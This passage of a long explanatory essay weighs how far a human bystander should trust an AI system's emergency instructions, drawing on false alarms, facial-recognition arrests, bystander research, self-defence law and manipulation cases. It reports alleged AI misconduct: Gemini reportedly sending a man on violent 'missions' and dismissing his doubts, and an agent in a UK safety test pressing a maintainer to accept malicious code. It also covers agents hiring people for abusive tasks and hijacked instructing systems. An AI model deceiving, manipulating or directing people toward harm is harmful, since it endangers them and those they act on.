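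The Baltimore Banner reported that the alert had gone to 15 people, including 10 in the police department. With so many recipients, one person missing the second message was enough to restart the response. The school system says staff outside its safety department receive alerts only for awareness, but nothing stopped the principal from acting on one.

The Baltimore Banner also reports that the inspector general found fewer than 1% of thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. That is close to the invented detector's 1%. The officers could hardly have taken this rate into account if they were told only that someone had a weapon. One of them told the boys after the search that "AI is not the best", according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

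An operator could end up in the officers' position, acting on instructions relayed by others who know more than she does. A dispatcher can cancel an instruction, but that protects people only if the operator hears about it before she acts.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

The Kenwood software mistook an object, but face-recognition software, which compares a photo with a database of faces, can pick out the wrong person. Even if it wrongly matched only one innocent face in a million, a search of 20 million photos would turn up about 20 innocent people. In the United States, police have wrongfully arrested at least 15 people after relying on incorrect matches, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

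Comparing the faces again is a poor check on a facial recognition match. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. In 2021, Maryland police arrested her for bank fraud there, and she spent six months in jail. A detective had claimed to confirm the match by comparing her photo with one of the suspect. But the software had selected her because she looked like the suspect, so the detective was likely to see a resemblance too. An operator whose system points out a wanted man would have the same difficulty, because an innocent man picked by the software would also look like the photo.

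Facts that the software did not use make a better check. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody in 2025 over bank fraud in North Dakota. 24 Chasa's *Американка прекара 108 дни в затвора заради погрешно лицево разпознаване с AI* reports that, according to her legal complaint, she has a neck tattoo and the suspect did not. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee. Police in West Fargo had declined to charge her because nobody had confirmed the facial recognition match, but police in neighbouring Fargo had treated it as a positive identification. Fargo's police later admitted mistakes in the investigation.

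The closest case to an operator acting on a voice in her ear comes from Reno, Nevada. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that in 2023 a casino's software matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Security guards stopped him and called the police. Killinger had several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photo. These should have cleared him, but the officer treated them as evidence of a larger crime and arrested him, saying he suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the licensing agency. In 2026, the officer testified that the arrest had needed corroboration and should never have happened. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the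 American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project have since taken up the case.

### From watching to striking

How much the operator should see for herself depends on what the system tells her to do.

| Instruction | What a mistake can do | What she should have seen or heard herself |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and report | Intrude on an innocent person's privacy | Nothing, if she can keep her distance |
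| Call the police | Bring armed officers to an innocent person | Nothing, if she tells them so |
| Shout or distract | Embarrass someone, or turn his anger on her | Something that needs interrupting, such as a person backed into a corner |
| Help the victim away | Separate people who want to be together, or help the wrong one | Who is in danger, and that this person wants to leave |
| Block | Trap or provoke an innocent person, and get her hit | One person going after another who is trying to get away |
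| Restrain | Injure him, or stop him breathing | The attack itself, without losing sight of the attacker since |
| Strike | Cause permanent injury or death | An attack that is about to cause serious injury, and no gentler way to stop it |

She needs stronger evidence for some instructions partly because following them wrongly would do more harm. If the alarm is right 1% of the time, she can act on it alone only if the good from a right instruction is at least about 100 times the harm from a wrong one. Watching from across the street might meet that condition. If the good and the harm are equal, she needs to see something about 100 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. If the harm is ten times the good, as in the invented example of force, she needs to see something about 1,000 times as likely.

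An intervention also gets harder to stop once it becomes physical. An operator can quickly put a phone away or apologise for shouting, but she can't take back a blow, and letting go of a struggling man may be dangerous.

Calling the police is low-risk only if she is careful about what she says. Saying "There's a man with a gun" could lead to another incident like the one at Kenwood. Saying "An AI system says he has a gun, but I can only see something dark in his hand" gives the dispatcher a better idea of how much to believe.

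Asking "Are you all right?" can interrupt an attack or reveal a false alarm, since people who are only playing will usually say so. It also lets the victim choose whether to accept help. *Bystander Intervention in Intimate Partner Violence*, a review of research on the outcomes of such interventions, reports a study in which victims tended to react better when bystanders approached them than when bystanders confronted the perpetrator. Another study in the review found that victims reacted more negatively to intervention in partner violence than in harassment, so the operator should be ready for a refusal.

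### What cameras show about bystanders who step in

A rule that the operator should never do more than call the police would avoid all these judgements. The usual argument for it is that stepping in is dangerous and best left to professionals. Studies of security-camera footage have tested part of that argument.

In *Would I be Helped*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, a small English city. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Bystanders made calming gestures, touched people soothingly, stood between the opponents, pulled an aggressor away, or comforted and helped a victim. People therefore usually step in, at least in city centres.

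Trying to calm a conflict also seems fairly safe. *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2020) covers 337 people who did only that. Twelve of them, or 3.6%, were physically attacked, compared with one of the 602 bystanders who stayed out of it. Six of the 12 were hit once, five were shoved several times, and none were attacked with a weapon. People who knew someone in the conflict were at higher risk, but an operator will usually be a stranger.

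Other conflicts are more dangerous. In *On the Actual Risk of Bystander Intervention* (2018), Liebst, Heinskou and Ejbye Ernst studied footage of serious night-time assaults in Copenhagen that had been reported to the police. They found that about one in six interventions led to some kind of attack on the person who stepped in. When Liebst and colleagues reanalysed the footage, they put the risk at just over one in ten for people who only tried to calm things down. They also cite a survey in which 17.8% of people who intervened in sexual assaults said they were hurt or threatened.

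These figures count against a blanket ban on the middle steps, such as asking if someone is all right or standing between two people. They give much less support to seizing a suspect on a machine's instruction. The people on film chose to act after seeing the conflict themselves, and those who thought it too dangerous could stay back. Philpot and colleagues excluded robberies and thefts, so their figures don't cover chasing a thief. Neither study measured how often interveners targeted the wrong person.

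Bystanders who intervene in a conflict are not necessarily fair. Ejbye-Ernst, Lindegaard and Bernasco studied whom bystanders approached during 46 conflicts in Amsterdam (*A CCTV-based analysis of target selection by guardians intervening in interpersonal conflicts*). According to NSCR, the institute behind the research, the bystanders tended to restrain their own friends and showed a gender bias.

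The gentler steps may also not be enough. Ejbye-Ernst's *Does Third-Party Intervention Matter* (2023), another study of Amsterdam footage, found that physically forceful intervention stopped people from fighting, whereas expressions of disapproval did not. An operator whose shouting has failed will feel pressure to grab someone. Getting help from other people is a better option, because they can help her separate the opponents without anyone throwing a punch. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology*, a review of this research, links successful de-escalation to larger groups and to how well they coordinate. An instructing system could help by telling her whom to ask.

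The other bystanders' reactions are also evidence. If a dozen people can see a supposed attack and none of them reacts for a minute or two, the alarm is probably false. She shouldn't infer much from the first few seconds, though, because people need time to understand what is happening.

### Whether "the system told me" is a defence

An operator who uses force may have to justify it in court, and the legal test depends on where she is. No court appears to have ruled yet on a bystander who used force because an AI system told her to, but existing rules give some guidance.

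In England and Wales, anyone may use reasonable force to defend themselves or another person, or to prevent a crime. Under the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, a criminal court judges the force by the facts as the defendant genuinely believed them to be, even if that belief was mistaken and unreasonable. The rule goes back to *R v Williams (Gladstone)*, from the 1980s. A man saw a youth rob a woman, grabbed him and knocked him to the ground. Williams, who saw only the struggle, punched the man to protect the youth. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction.

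An operator who truly believed an AI system's false report of a stabbing could have a defence in an English criminal court, provided the force she used would have been reasonable against a real stabbing. The jury might not accept that she believed the report, particularly if she knew that 99 alarms in 100 were false. If the man she injured sued her, she would also have to show that her mistake was reasonable, under the House of Lords' decision in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008).

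A citizen's arrest is harder to justify. In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a member of the public to arrest a suspect only for fairly serious offences, when the person has reasonable grounds for suspicion, the arrest is necessary (for example, to prevent an injury or an escape), and it isn't practical for a police officer to make it instead. If the crime is already over, someone must actually have committed it. In *R v Self* (1992), shop staff and a passer-by tried to detain a man over a bar of chocolate. Because the jury acquitted him of theft, the Court of Appeal held that he had not been resisting a lawful arrest.

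*O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996) is the closest case on whether an instruction can supply reasonable grounds. The House of Lords held that a police officer can base a suspicion on what other people tell him, but that a superior's order to arrest someone is not enough alone. If courts treated an AI system the same way, an operator told only "hold that man" would have no reasonable grounds, but she might have them if the system told her "he has just stabbed the woman in the red coat", depending on what she knew about its record.

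Even in criminal cases, New York requires a reasonable belief for self-defence or defence of others. The state's highest court confirmed this in *People v. Goetz* (1986), after Bernhard Goetz had shot four young men on a subway train and said he feared a robbery. A citizen's arrest has a stricter requirement. The suspect must actually have committed the crime and, for anything less than a felony, must have done so in the presence of the person arresting him. An operator who arrests an innocent person therefore acts unlawfully, however convincing the system was. Georgia repealed most of its citizen's arrest law in 2021, after three men chased Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man out jogging, and one of them shot him dead. The men had said they suspected him of burglary.

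German law allows anyone to defend another person against an attack that is under way or about to happen. Anyone may also detain a person caught in the act, or pursued straight afterwards, who might flee or whose identity is unclear. A face match linking someone to a robbery last week would not meet that test. Germany also punishes people who fail to help in an emergency when they could reasonably do so without considerable danger to themselves. An operator who refused to tackle an attacker but called the police would probably have done enough.

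### When the system sees a weapon that the operator cannot

The best case for following an instruction to use force is that the system may have information that Williams lacks. Another camera may show a knife behind a man's back, or may have recorded the start of the fight, which she missed. If she waits until she sees the knife herself, the man may already have used it.

This argument has some weight if the only alternative to tackling the man is doing nothing. A death might well be more than 100 times as bad as an innocent man's bruised shoulder, and at that ratio even an alarm that is right 1% of the time would justify a tackle. But the operator can also shout a warning. If a shout would save the victim in 60 of every 100 cases in which a tackle would, the tackle adds only the other 40, so the death would have to be about 250 times as bad as the harm to an innocent man. That harm can easily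 exceed a bruise, because he may fall badly or fight back, or a bystander may attack the operator.

A hidden knife is also a reason to keep away from the man. If the system says "he has a knife, get back", she should move at once, because if it is wrong she has only taken a few steps and perhaps embarrassed herself. If it says "he has a knife, grab him", the claim makes the instruction more urgent but also more dangerous for her, and she can't check it from where she stands. Someone who had taken over the system and wanted the man hurt would say the same thing. She can't count on her own doubts to protect her either, since people in the simulated drone experiments often gave up correct judgements when a robot disagreed.

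The system's information is more useful when the person has already seen the attack herself, because she doesn't have to rely on the system to identify the attacker. If she sees a man beating someone and the system warns her that he is reaching for a knife, she can watch the arm he is reaching with, or pull the victim away instead of stepping between them.

Suppose, though, that all she can see is a man bending over a woman on a bench, with his back turned. The system says he has a knife in his left hand and tells her to knock him down. She should stay out of reach, call out to the woman and move to where she can see his hand. If he is tying the woman's shoelace, nobody gets hurt. If he has a knife, the shout may make him run, but it may also come too late to save the woman, when a tackle might have saved her.

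## When the operator is being used without knowing it

Following an instruction can cause serious harm even if nobody near the operator gets hurt. Holding a door open, passing on a message or handing someone a key could each be part of a crime that happens later or in another building. A person who carries out part of a harmful plan without knowing its purpose is an unwitting instrument.

Checking each step more carefully does not solve this problem. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an operator's check catches 60% of steps that have something visibly wrong with them. If all ten do, and her checks are independent, she will almost certainly catch at least one, but if none do, she will catch nothing. For example, holding a door open for a thief looks just like holding it open for a stretcher. In the terms used earlier for crime alarms, the likelihood ratio of such a step is about one, so she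 can't use it to judge whether the plan is harmful.

If several people each carry out a few steps of a plan, none of them can work out the whole plan from her own part. Knowing the purpose would help, but the system is usually the operator's only source for it. So she has to look beyond the step itself, for example at who else is allowed to know about it. Two cases from before AI systems could direct people show what someone in this position can notice.

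### The prank at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 13 February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur International Airport put their hands on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the older half-brother of North Korea's leader, and left traces of VX, a banned nerve agent. He died within about 20 minutes. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Đoàn Thị Hương from Vietnam, said they had thought they were filming a prank show.

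Aisyah's and Hương's lawyers said that men who hid that they were North Korean had recruited the women a few weeks earlier. Both women had played similar tricks on strangers, Aisyah at least ten times and Hương four. They would touch a man's face or kiss his cheek, then apologise and run away. If this account is true, each harmless prank made the next seem safer, although the earlier pranks were no evidence of the purpose of the last one.

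Some experts suggested that each woman carried a different ingredient and that the ingredients formed VX only when they mixed on Kim's face. If so, even a laboratory test of one woman's hands beforehand might not have found the poison.

How much the women knew is disputed. Malaysia's police chief said they had known the liquid was toxic, and security cameras showed them hurrying to separate toilets afterwards. Hương's lawyers replied that she seemed to touch her hair before washing her hands, which someone who knew about the poison would be unlikely to do. In August 2018, the trial judge ruled that both women had a case to answer. He noted that there was no hidden film crew and that nobody had tried to tell Kim it was a prank.

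The court never reached a verdict on the murder charges. Prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah in March 2019, after the Indonesian government asked for her release. Hương pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means and left prison that May.

Whatever the women knew, the judge's remark suggests that an operator can check a story by looking for what else would be there if it were true. A prank show needs somebody to film it, and an emergency usually has a casualty, a danger or other people reacting. The women could also see that the man had not agreed to have his face touched, though the targets of most pranks haven't agreed either.

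A bar owner in Hanoi told Vietnamese police that the recruiter had first offered the acting job to her. She turned it down because she had a small son to look after, and then introduced the recruiter to Hương. Nothing about the offer had made her suspicious, so she avoided the plot by luck.

### The police officer on the telephone

In the telephone hoaxes, some people refused because they could see something was wrong. *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (Acree, 2009), a Kentucky Court of Appeals opinion, describes a caller who posed as a police officer between 1994 and 2004 and persuaded restaurant managers, employees and outsiders to strip-search people and, in some cases, sexually assault them. He succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's restaurants alone. The expert witnesses agreed that people obeyed him because they had a strong instinct to obey apparent authority.

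In April 2004, a man phoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and told an assistant manager that he was investigating a theft. She thought his description fitted an 18-year-old employee. On his instructions, she told the young woman to choose between a search in the office and arrest, made her undress bit by bit, and took her clothes and phone. The young woman objected and asked to leave, but the ordeal lasted more than three hours.

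A cook was the first to refuse. The caller told him to take away the apron that the young woman was holding in front of her and to describe her body. He told the assistant manager that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. He could refuse without knowing that the caller was a fraud, because the request would have been wrong even from a real police officer. But he told nobody else, and the caller then had the assistant manager send for her fiancé, who obeyed the caller for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the young woman.

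The assistant manager later asked a maintenance man to take over, but he also refused to do what the caller wanted, and he and several other employees realised that the call was a hoax. By some accounts, the assistant manager then phoned her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line. Her boss had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer. The lie had lasted through three hours of talking to the caller, and was exposed by this call to someone he didn't control.

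The cook and the maintenance man had an advantage over the assistant manager because they came in late. She had agreed to a series of demands, each only a little worse than the last, while they saw at once how extreme the situation had become. Newcomers ended other hoaxes too. In Idaho in 1999, a colleague walked in and confronted the caller, who hung up. In Florida in 2003, the abuse stopped when another manager came in for some keys. Not every newcomer stops the hoax, though, since the fiancé was one too. If nobody is there to walk in, an operator can ask herself whether she would have agreed to the latest instruction if it had been the first.

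The people at the restaurant also saw different parts of what was happening. A second assistant manager brought the apron and went back to work. The first assistant manager looked in only occasionally and learned of the assault afterwards.

McDonald's lawyers had known about the earlier hoaxes. Acree found that the evidence supported the conclusions that the company had consciously decided not to warn its restaurants and that a warning or training would have prevented further hoaxes. This suggests that people resist this kind of manipulation better if they have heard of it before, though it is a court's judgement rather than an experimental result.

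### Tasks that software posts for people

AI agents can now hire strangers through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened for this purpose in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 tasks from the site, which typically paid $25 per worker. Of these, 99 came through programmatic channels, which let software post tasks without using the website.

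Those 99 tasks may not all have come from AI agents acting alone, because a person can direct the software or write the whole task. The count could also be too low, since software can operate a website too. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence that people were misusing the marketplace, but only suggestive evidence that AI agents were going beyond what their users wanted. They saw no case of an intruder taking over an agent, though they think the marketplace's design would allow it.

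They sorted the abusive tasks into six kinds:

- creating fraudulent accounts
- impersonating someone, for example in job interviews
- gathering information about places, organisations or people
- manipulating social media
- getting round login checks
- abusing referral schemes

The researchers also tested seven simple screening rules, one of which looked for requests to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 (17.2%) of all 303 tasks, which include the 99 programmatic tasks and those that people posted through the website. The researchers judged 51 of the flagged tasks abusive and one a false alarm. The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because the researchers wrote them after labelling this set. The totals are also uncertain, since the counts for the six kinds of abuse add up to only 35, and the paper does not explain the difference.

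For seven of the tasks, workers had to phone an organisation and report what they learned to a web address. One task was to find out the opening hours of a public institution, and a worker who saw only that task would have had no reason to hesitate. The researchers could see all seven and classed them as reconnaissance. But they did not know what the answers were for, and someone may have just been updating a directory.

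The workers could not tell who was hiring them either. The marketplace labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that were posted programmatically. None of this happened in an emergency, and the tasks cover only about two weeks on a new website. But these workers had time to think and look things up, which an operator next to a casualty usually doesn't.

### The "missions" in Gavalas v. Google

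A lawsuit filed in March 2026 makes much graver claims about a chatbot directing a person. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his father is suing Google over its chatbot, Gemini. According to the complaint, as described in The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a captive conscious being and that he had been chosen to free it, then sent him on "missions". It allegedly told him to go to a storage facility near Miami International Airport, intercept a truck and stage an accident that would destroy all records and witnesses. The complaint says he drove there with knives and tactical gear, and that the attack would have happened if a truck had appeared.

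Google disputes part of this account. In a statement reported in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the company said Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, but acknowledged that its models "are not perfect". The case is in federal court in California, and no court had tested the allegations as of March 2026.

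If the allegations are true, Gavalas, unlike the usual unwitting instrument, would have known that the mission was violent, but he believed a false story that seemed to justify it. The Indian Express reports that he once asked the chatbot whether they were playing a realistic game, and that it allegedly dismissed his doubt. That would be an extreme example of why asking the same system again is a poor check. If Google's account is also right, the chatbot's reminders that it was an AI didn't stop him from believing the story either.

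A list of warning signs may be of little use to someone who already believes a story like this one. He is more likely to need another person who can see what he is doing and doesn't share the belief.

### Why a good explanation is weak proof

According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent in one of its tests had pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. An operator seldom has anything as easy to inspect as code, and may have to judge an instruction by the reasons the system gives for it.

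AI systems are very good at giving reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid to research them. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

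AI systems can also persuade people to act. In the last experiment, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they give. In the first experiment, they wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. An instructing system that speaks in short sentences would probably lose much of its advantage, but it might still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and the operator would have less time to object. The experiments used text and were mostly about politics, so they can't show how persuasive a voice would be in an emergency.

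They also didn't test whether people can tell honest explanations from dishonest ones. If a system can explain a harmful instruction nearly as convincingly as a helpful one, a convincing explanation has a likelihood ratio close to one, just like holding a door open, so it barely helps the operator tell which kind of instruction it is. By the end of Jones and colleagues' experiment, students were accepting an AI adviser's false answers about as readily as its true ones, which suggests this is a realistic worry.

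An explanation is more useful if it contains something the operator can check. "Hold that door, because the ambulance crew is bringing a stretcher" gives her a reason to look down the corridor. If she sees the stretcher, she can rely on her own eyes. If she sees nobody, she has learned something the system did not tell her. A long account of why the door matters should not reassure her much, however coherent it is, if she can't check any of it by looking or by asking someone.

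### Which warning signs are worth noticing

Public warnings about fraud often list pressure to act quickly and refusal to explain as signs. These signs help less in an emergency, because a system trying to save a man whose heart has stopped will also rush the operator and put off explaining. Four other signs better distinguish harmful plans from genuine emergencies, although each can have an innocent cause.

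| Sign | Innocent cause | When it should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Almost any emergency | Only alongside another sign |
| No explanation | No time to give one | When there is time and she has asked |
| Secrecy | Hiding from an attacker | The system tells her to hide something from the dispatcher, the police or staff |
| Being kept from other help | Too many people around the casualty | The system tells her to hang up on the dispatcher or send a nurse away |
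| A step unconnected to the emergency | Fetching equipment or clearing a path | She can't see how leaving the step out would hurt anyone |
| Harm to someone who has not consented | Treating an unconscious person | The person at risk is neither the one she is helping nor a threat to anyone |

The operator should consider whether the person being acted on would agree freely if they understood what was happening. An unconscious man can't agree to chest compressions, but almost anyone in his position would want them. The young woman in Kentucky agreed to the search, but only because the caller had threatened her with arrest.

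Some signs of a harmful plan are stronger evidence than others. Suppose an operator initially puts the chance that a plan is harmful at 1 in 10,000. If 95% of harmful plans and 90% of genuine emergencies involve urgency, an order to hurry raises that chance only to about 1 in 9,500. If 60% of harmful plans but only 2% of genuine emergencies involve secrecy, a request for secrecy raises it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 330. Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers are only illustrative.

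Even with a 1 in 330 chance of being dishonest, the system is almost certainly honest. Under the earlier limits, that chance is low enough for the operator to keep doing chest compressions but too high for her to grab a suspect. She can refuse an instruction that could help someone do great harm without first deciding that the system is malicious.

If she hears no request for secrecy, the same invented rates lower the chance of a harmful plan only to about 1 in 24,500. The absence of a warning sign should therefore reassure her only a little, and even less if the planner knows which signs she is looking for. But a planner may find it hard to give up secrecy, because a dispatcher or guard who heard about the plan might recognise it as harmful. A planner can easily make a plan sound urgent, which is another reason why urgency is such a poor guide.

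### Two emergencies on a station platform

The man who collapsed on the station platform is a genuine case. The system urgently tells the operator to kneel and push on his chest, then to open his shirt, then to send a stranger running to the ticket hall for a green box on the wall. It explains none of this. The errand has no obvious purpose, and she has to treat the man roughly without his agreement.

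On a closer look, none of the stronger signs is present. The dispatcher is on loudspeaker and can hear every instruction. The errand brings in another person, and the label on the box shows that it holds a defibrillator. The only person she might hurt is the one she is trying to save. She should keep pushing throughout, and she can notice all of this without stopping.

Now suppose an ambulance crew has taken over. The system tells her to look through the man's jacket for a medical card, and she finds a staff pass for the station. It tells her to take the pass to someone waiting at a side door, end the call with the dispatcher, and not mention the pass to the guard. It says there is no time to explain.

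Looking for the medical card was sensible, but she should now keep the pass, stay on the line and tell the guard. The crew doesn't need the pass to treat the man, and the system's instructions would keep both the dispatcher and the guard from knowing about it. She could hand over the pass without touching anyone, but whoever is behind the side door has not agreed to let a stranger in. Even if the system had a good reason, the delay is unlikely to hurt the patient, who is already with the crew.

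The list would have helped her less if the system had said that a second crew needed the side door and had not asked her to hide anything, because the step would then have been plausibly connected to the emergency. She could still have given the pass to the guard and asked him to open the door. A real crew would have got in almost as quickly, and the guard would have seen who was waiting.

### Innocent agents and wilful blindness

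Under an old rule of criminal law in England and in countries whose law derives from English law, someone who gets an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Lawyers call the unwitting person an innocent agent.

The classic example is *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the woman looking after him a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. The woman thought the baby didn't need medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Her five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the carer nor her son meant any harm. Like the cook in Kentucky, the carer declined to follow the instruction but left the danger in place.

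Other countries have similar rules. US federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the one causing it did it directly, and German law punishes anyone who commits an offence "through another".

An innocent agent is innocent only of crimes that require knowledge or intent she didn't have. An operator who carries a pass to a side door may know nothing about the robbery it makes possible. But if she knocks a guard down because the system tells her to, she knows she is using force, and she needs a defence such as a genuine belief that he was attacking someone. Believing that an order comes from a proper authority is usually not enough. The fiancé in Kentucky may have thought he was obeying a police officer, but he knew what he was doing to the young woman, and he went to prison. The assistant manager accepted a misdemeanour conviction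 without admitting guilt.

An operator who did not know about a plan can also be guilty of a crime based on carelessness. In many countries, a court could convict her of manslaughter if someone died because she ignored an obvious danger, though her carelessness would have to be extreme.

The operator also cannot protect herself by avoiding the truth. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact much as if she knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness alone is not enough.

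An operator who asks no questions because a man is bleeding to death is therefore not wilfully blind. She might be if she strongly suspected that the pass was for a robbery and hung up to stop the dispatcher from confirming it. Under this doctrine, someone who carries on after noticing the warning signs can be in a worse legal position than someone who never noticed them. That is no reason to avoid learning the signs, since an operator who tells the dispatcher about her suspicion is not avoiding the truth.

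### When the planner is not a legal person

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the person who planned the crime is guilty instead of the person who carried it out. This applies if an intruder has taken over the instructing system. The intruder is then guilty of the crime, and the system is only the means of reaching the operator.

It doesn't work if the system arrived at the harmful plan by itself. AI systems are not legal persons, so prosecutors can't charge them. The operator carried out the act but did not know what it was for, and the company that built the system may not have intended the harm. If someone dies, there might be no one to convict of murder, even though the same plan would be murder if a person had made it.

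Prosecutors might still charge a company or its managers over their own failures, such as ignoring clear warnings that the system was dangerous. Victims can also sue for negligence or for a defective product. The Gavalas family is suing over Google's design choices. According to CBS News, the family argues in its complaint that the chatbot's behaviour was the expected result of its design and training and "was not a malfunction".

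In the Kentucky case, a civil court held a company liable even though nobody was convicted of directing the abuse. Police charged a man they suspected of being the caller, but a jury acquitted him. In the young woman's lawsuit, the jury assigned half of the damages to the unknown caller and half to McDonald's. Acree records that the trial court still made McDonald's liable for the whole amount, more than $6 million for the young woman alone. The appeal court reduced only the punitive damages awarded to the assistant manager.

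McDonald's was vulnerable because it had known about the earlier calls. A company whose system had already told other operators to hide things from dispatchers might be similarly vulnerable if it had warned nobody. A company with no reason to expect such a plan would have a better defence, so the victim might get nothing.

The gap is also dangerous for the operator, because she may be the only person the police can find. After Kim Jong-nam's death, four North Korean suspects reached Pyongyang and never stood trial, while the two women faced a charge that carried a mandatory death sentence. An operator who followed an AI system could find it just as hard to prove what she believed. Her best evidence would be a complete recording of the instructions, kept by someone other than the company that runs the system.

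## Setting the operator's discretion in advance

An operator who has to decide during an emergency how far to trust an AI system will either lose time or guess. Another party can settle much of this beforehand, whether it is an ambulance service that sends instructions to callers' phones, an employer that gives its guards earpieces, or the system's maker. It could set one rule for every instruction, or give the operator more discretion over some instructions than others.

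### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to always follow the system. The best argument for it is that an untrained operator's judgement adds little. People in the experiments were so poor at telling right advice from wrong that it isn't worth having an operator check instructions for chest compressions. The argument against it comes from the restaurant hoaxes, since anyone who took over the system could make the same escalating demands of an operator who had to obey.

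A rule-writer could instead let the operator refuse whatever is plainly wrong, such as chest compressions for a man who is talking to her. She can notice that he is talking as she gets into position, so the rule causes almost no delay. However, the rule doesn't cover instructions that look harmless but aren't, such as carrying a staff pass to a side door, which could let a thief into a station.

If the operator follows only instructions she understands and can check, she will ask what the pass is for. This rule gives the best protection against a hidden plan. But it fails when a defibrillator tells her to press its button, because the man could die while she tries to confirm that he needs a shock.

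Finally, she could treat every instruction as advice. Earp and colleagues point out that a boss may give orders to an employee but not the other way round, because the relationship determines who may command whom. A passer-by has no relationship with the AI system that would entitle it to command her. But if two bystanders are lifting a casualty on the system's count, and one lifts while the other is still weighing the advice, they may drop him. Calling an instruction advice may also make little difference to whether people follow it, since everyone in the main staged-fire experiment followed the guide robot although nobody had ordered them to.

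Each rule fails for a different kind of instruction, which is a reason to set a separate rule for each kind. Aviation has done this with collision warnings, which pilots must obey almost without exception.

### What a collision warning tells a pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. If one comes too close, TCAS first warns the pilots to look out for it. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. For example, a voice says "Climb, climb" and the instruments show how fast to climb. As *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains, TCAS gives only vertical instructions because its horizontal data are too noisy. When both aircraft receive advisories, their TCAS units coordinate so that one goes up and the other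 down.

Pilots should start to respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if TCAS strengthens or reverses its advisory. TCAS is a type of airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). The UK's rule, in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, is that pilots must follow the advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. A warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground therefore takes priority.

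This rule makes no exception for pilots who think they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one. US guidance has been looser, letting pilots decline if they are certain they see the right aircraft.

The rule also forbids pilots ever to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. A pilot who is told to climb but can't should not descend, since the other aircraft may be descending. A first-aid rule could include the same ban. An operator who doubts the instruction to leave the glass in the cyclist's wound could stop and ask, but she should not pull the glass out.

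### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the advisories. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

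The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller rather than TCAS. Their operating manual described controllers' instructions as the main protection against collisions, and German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. If the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS, the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath them, so instructions that only one of two people follows can be more dangerous than no instructions.

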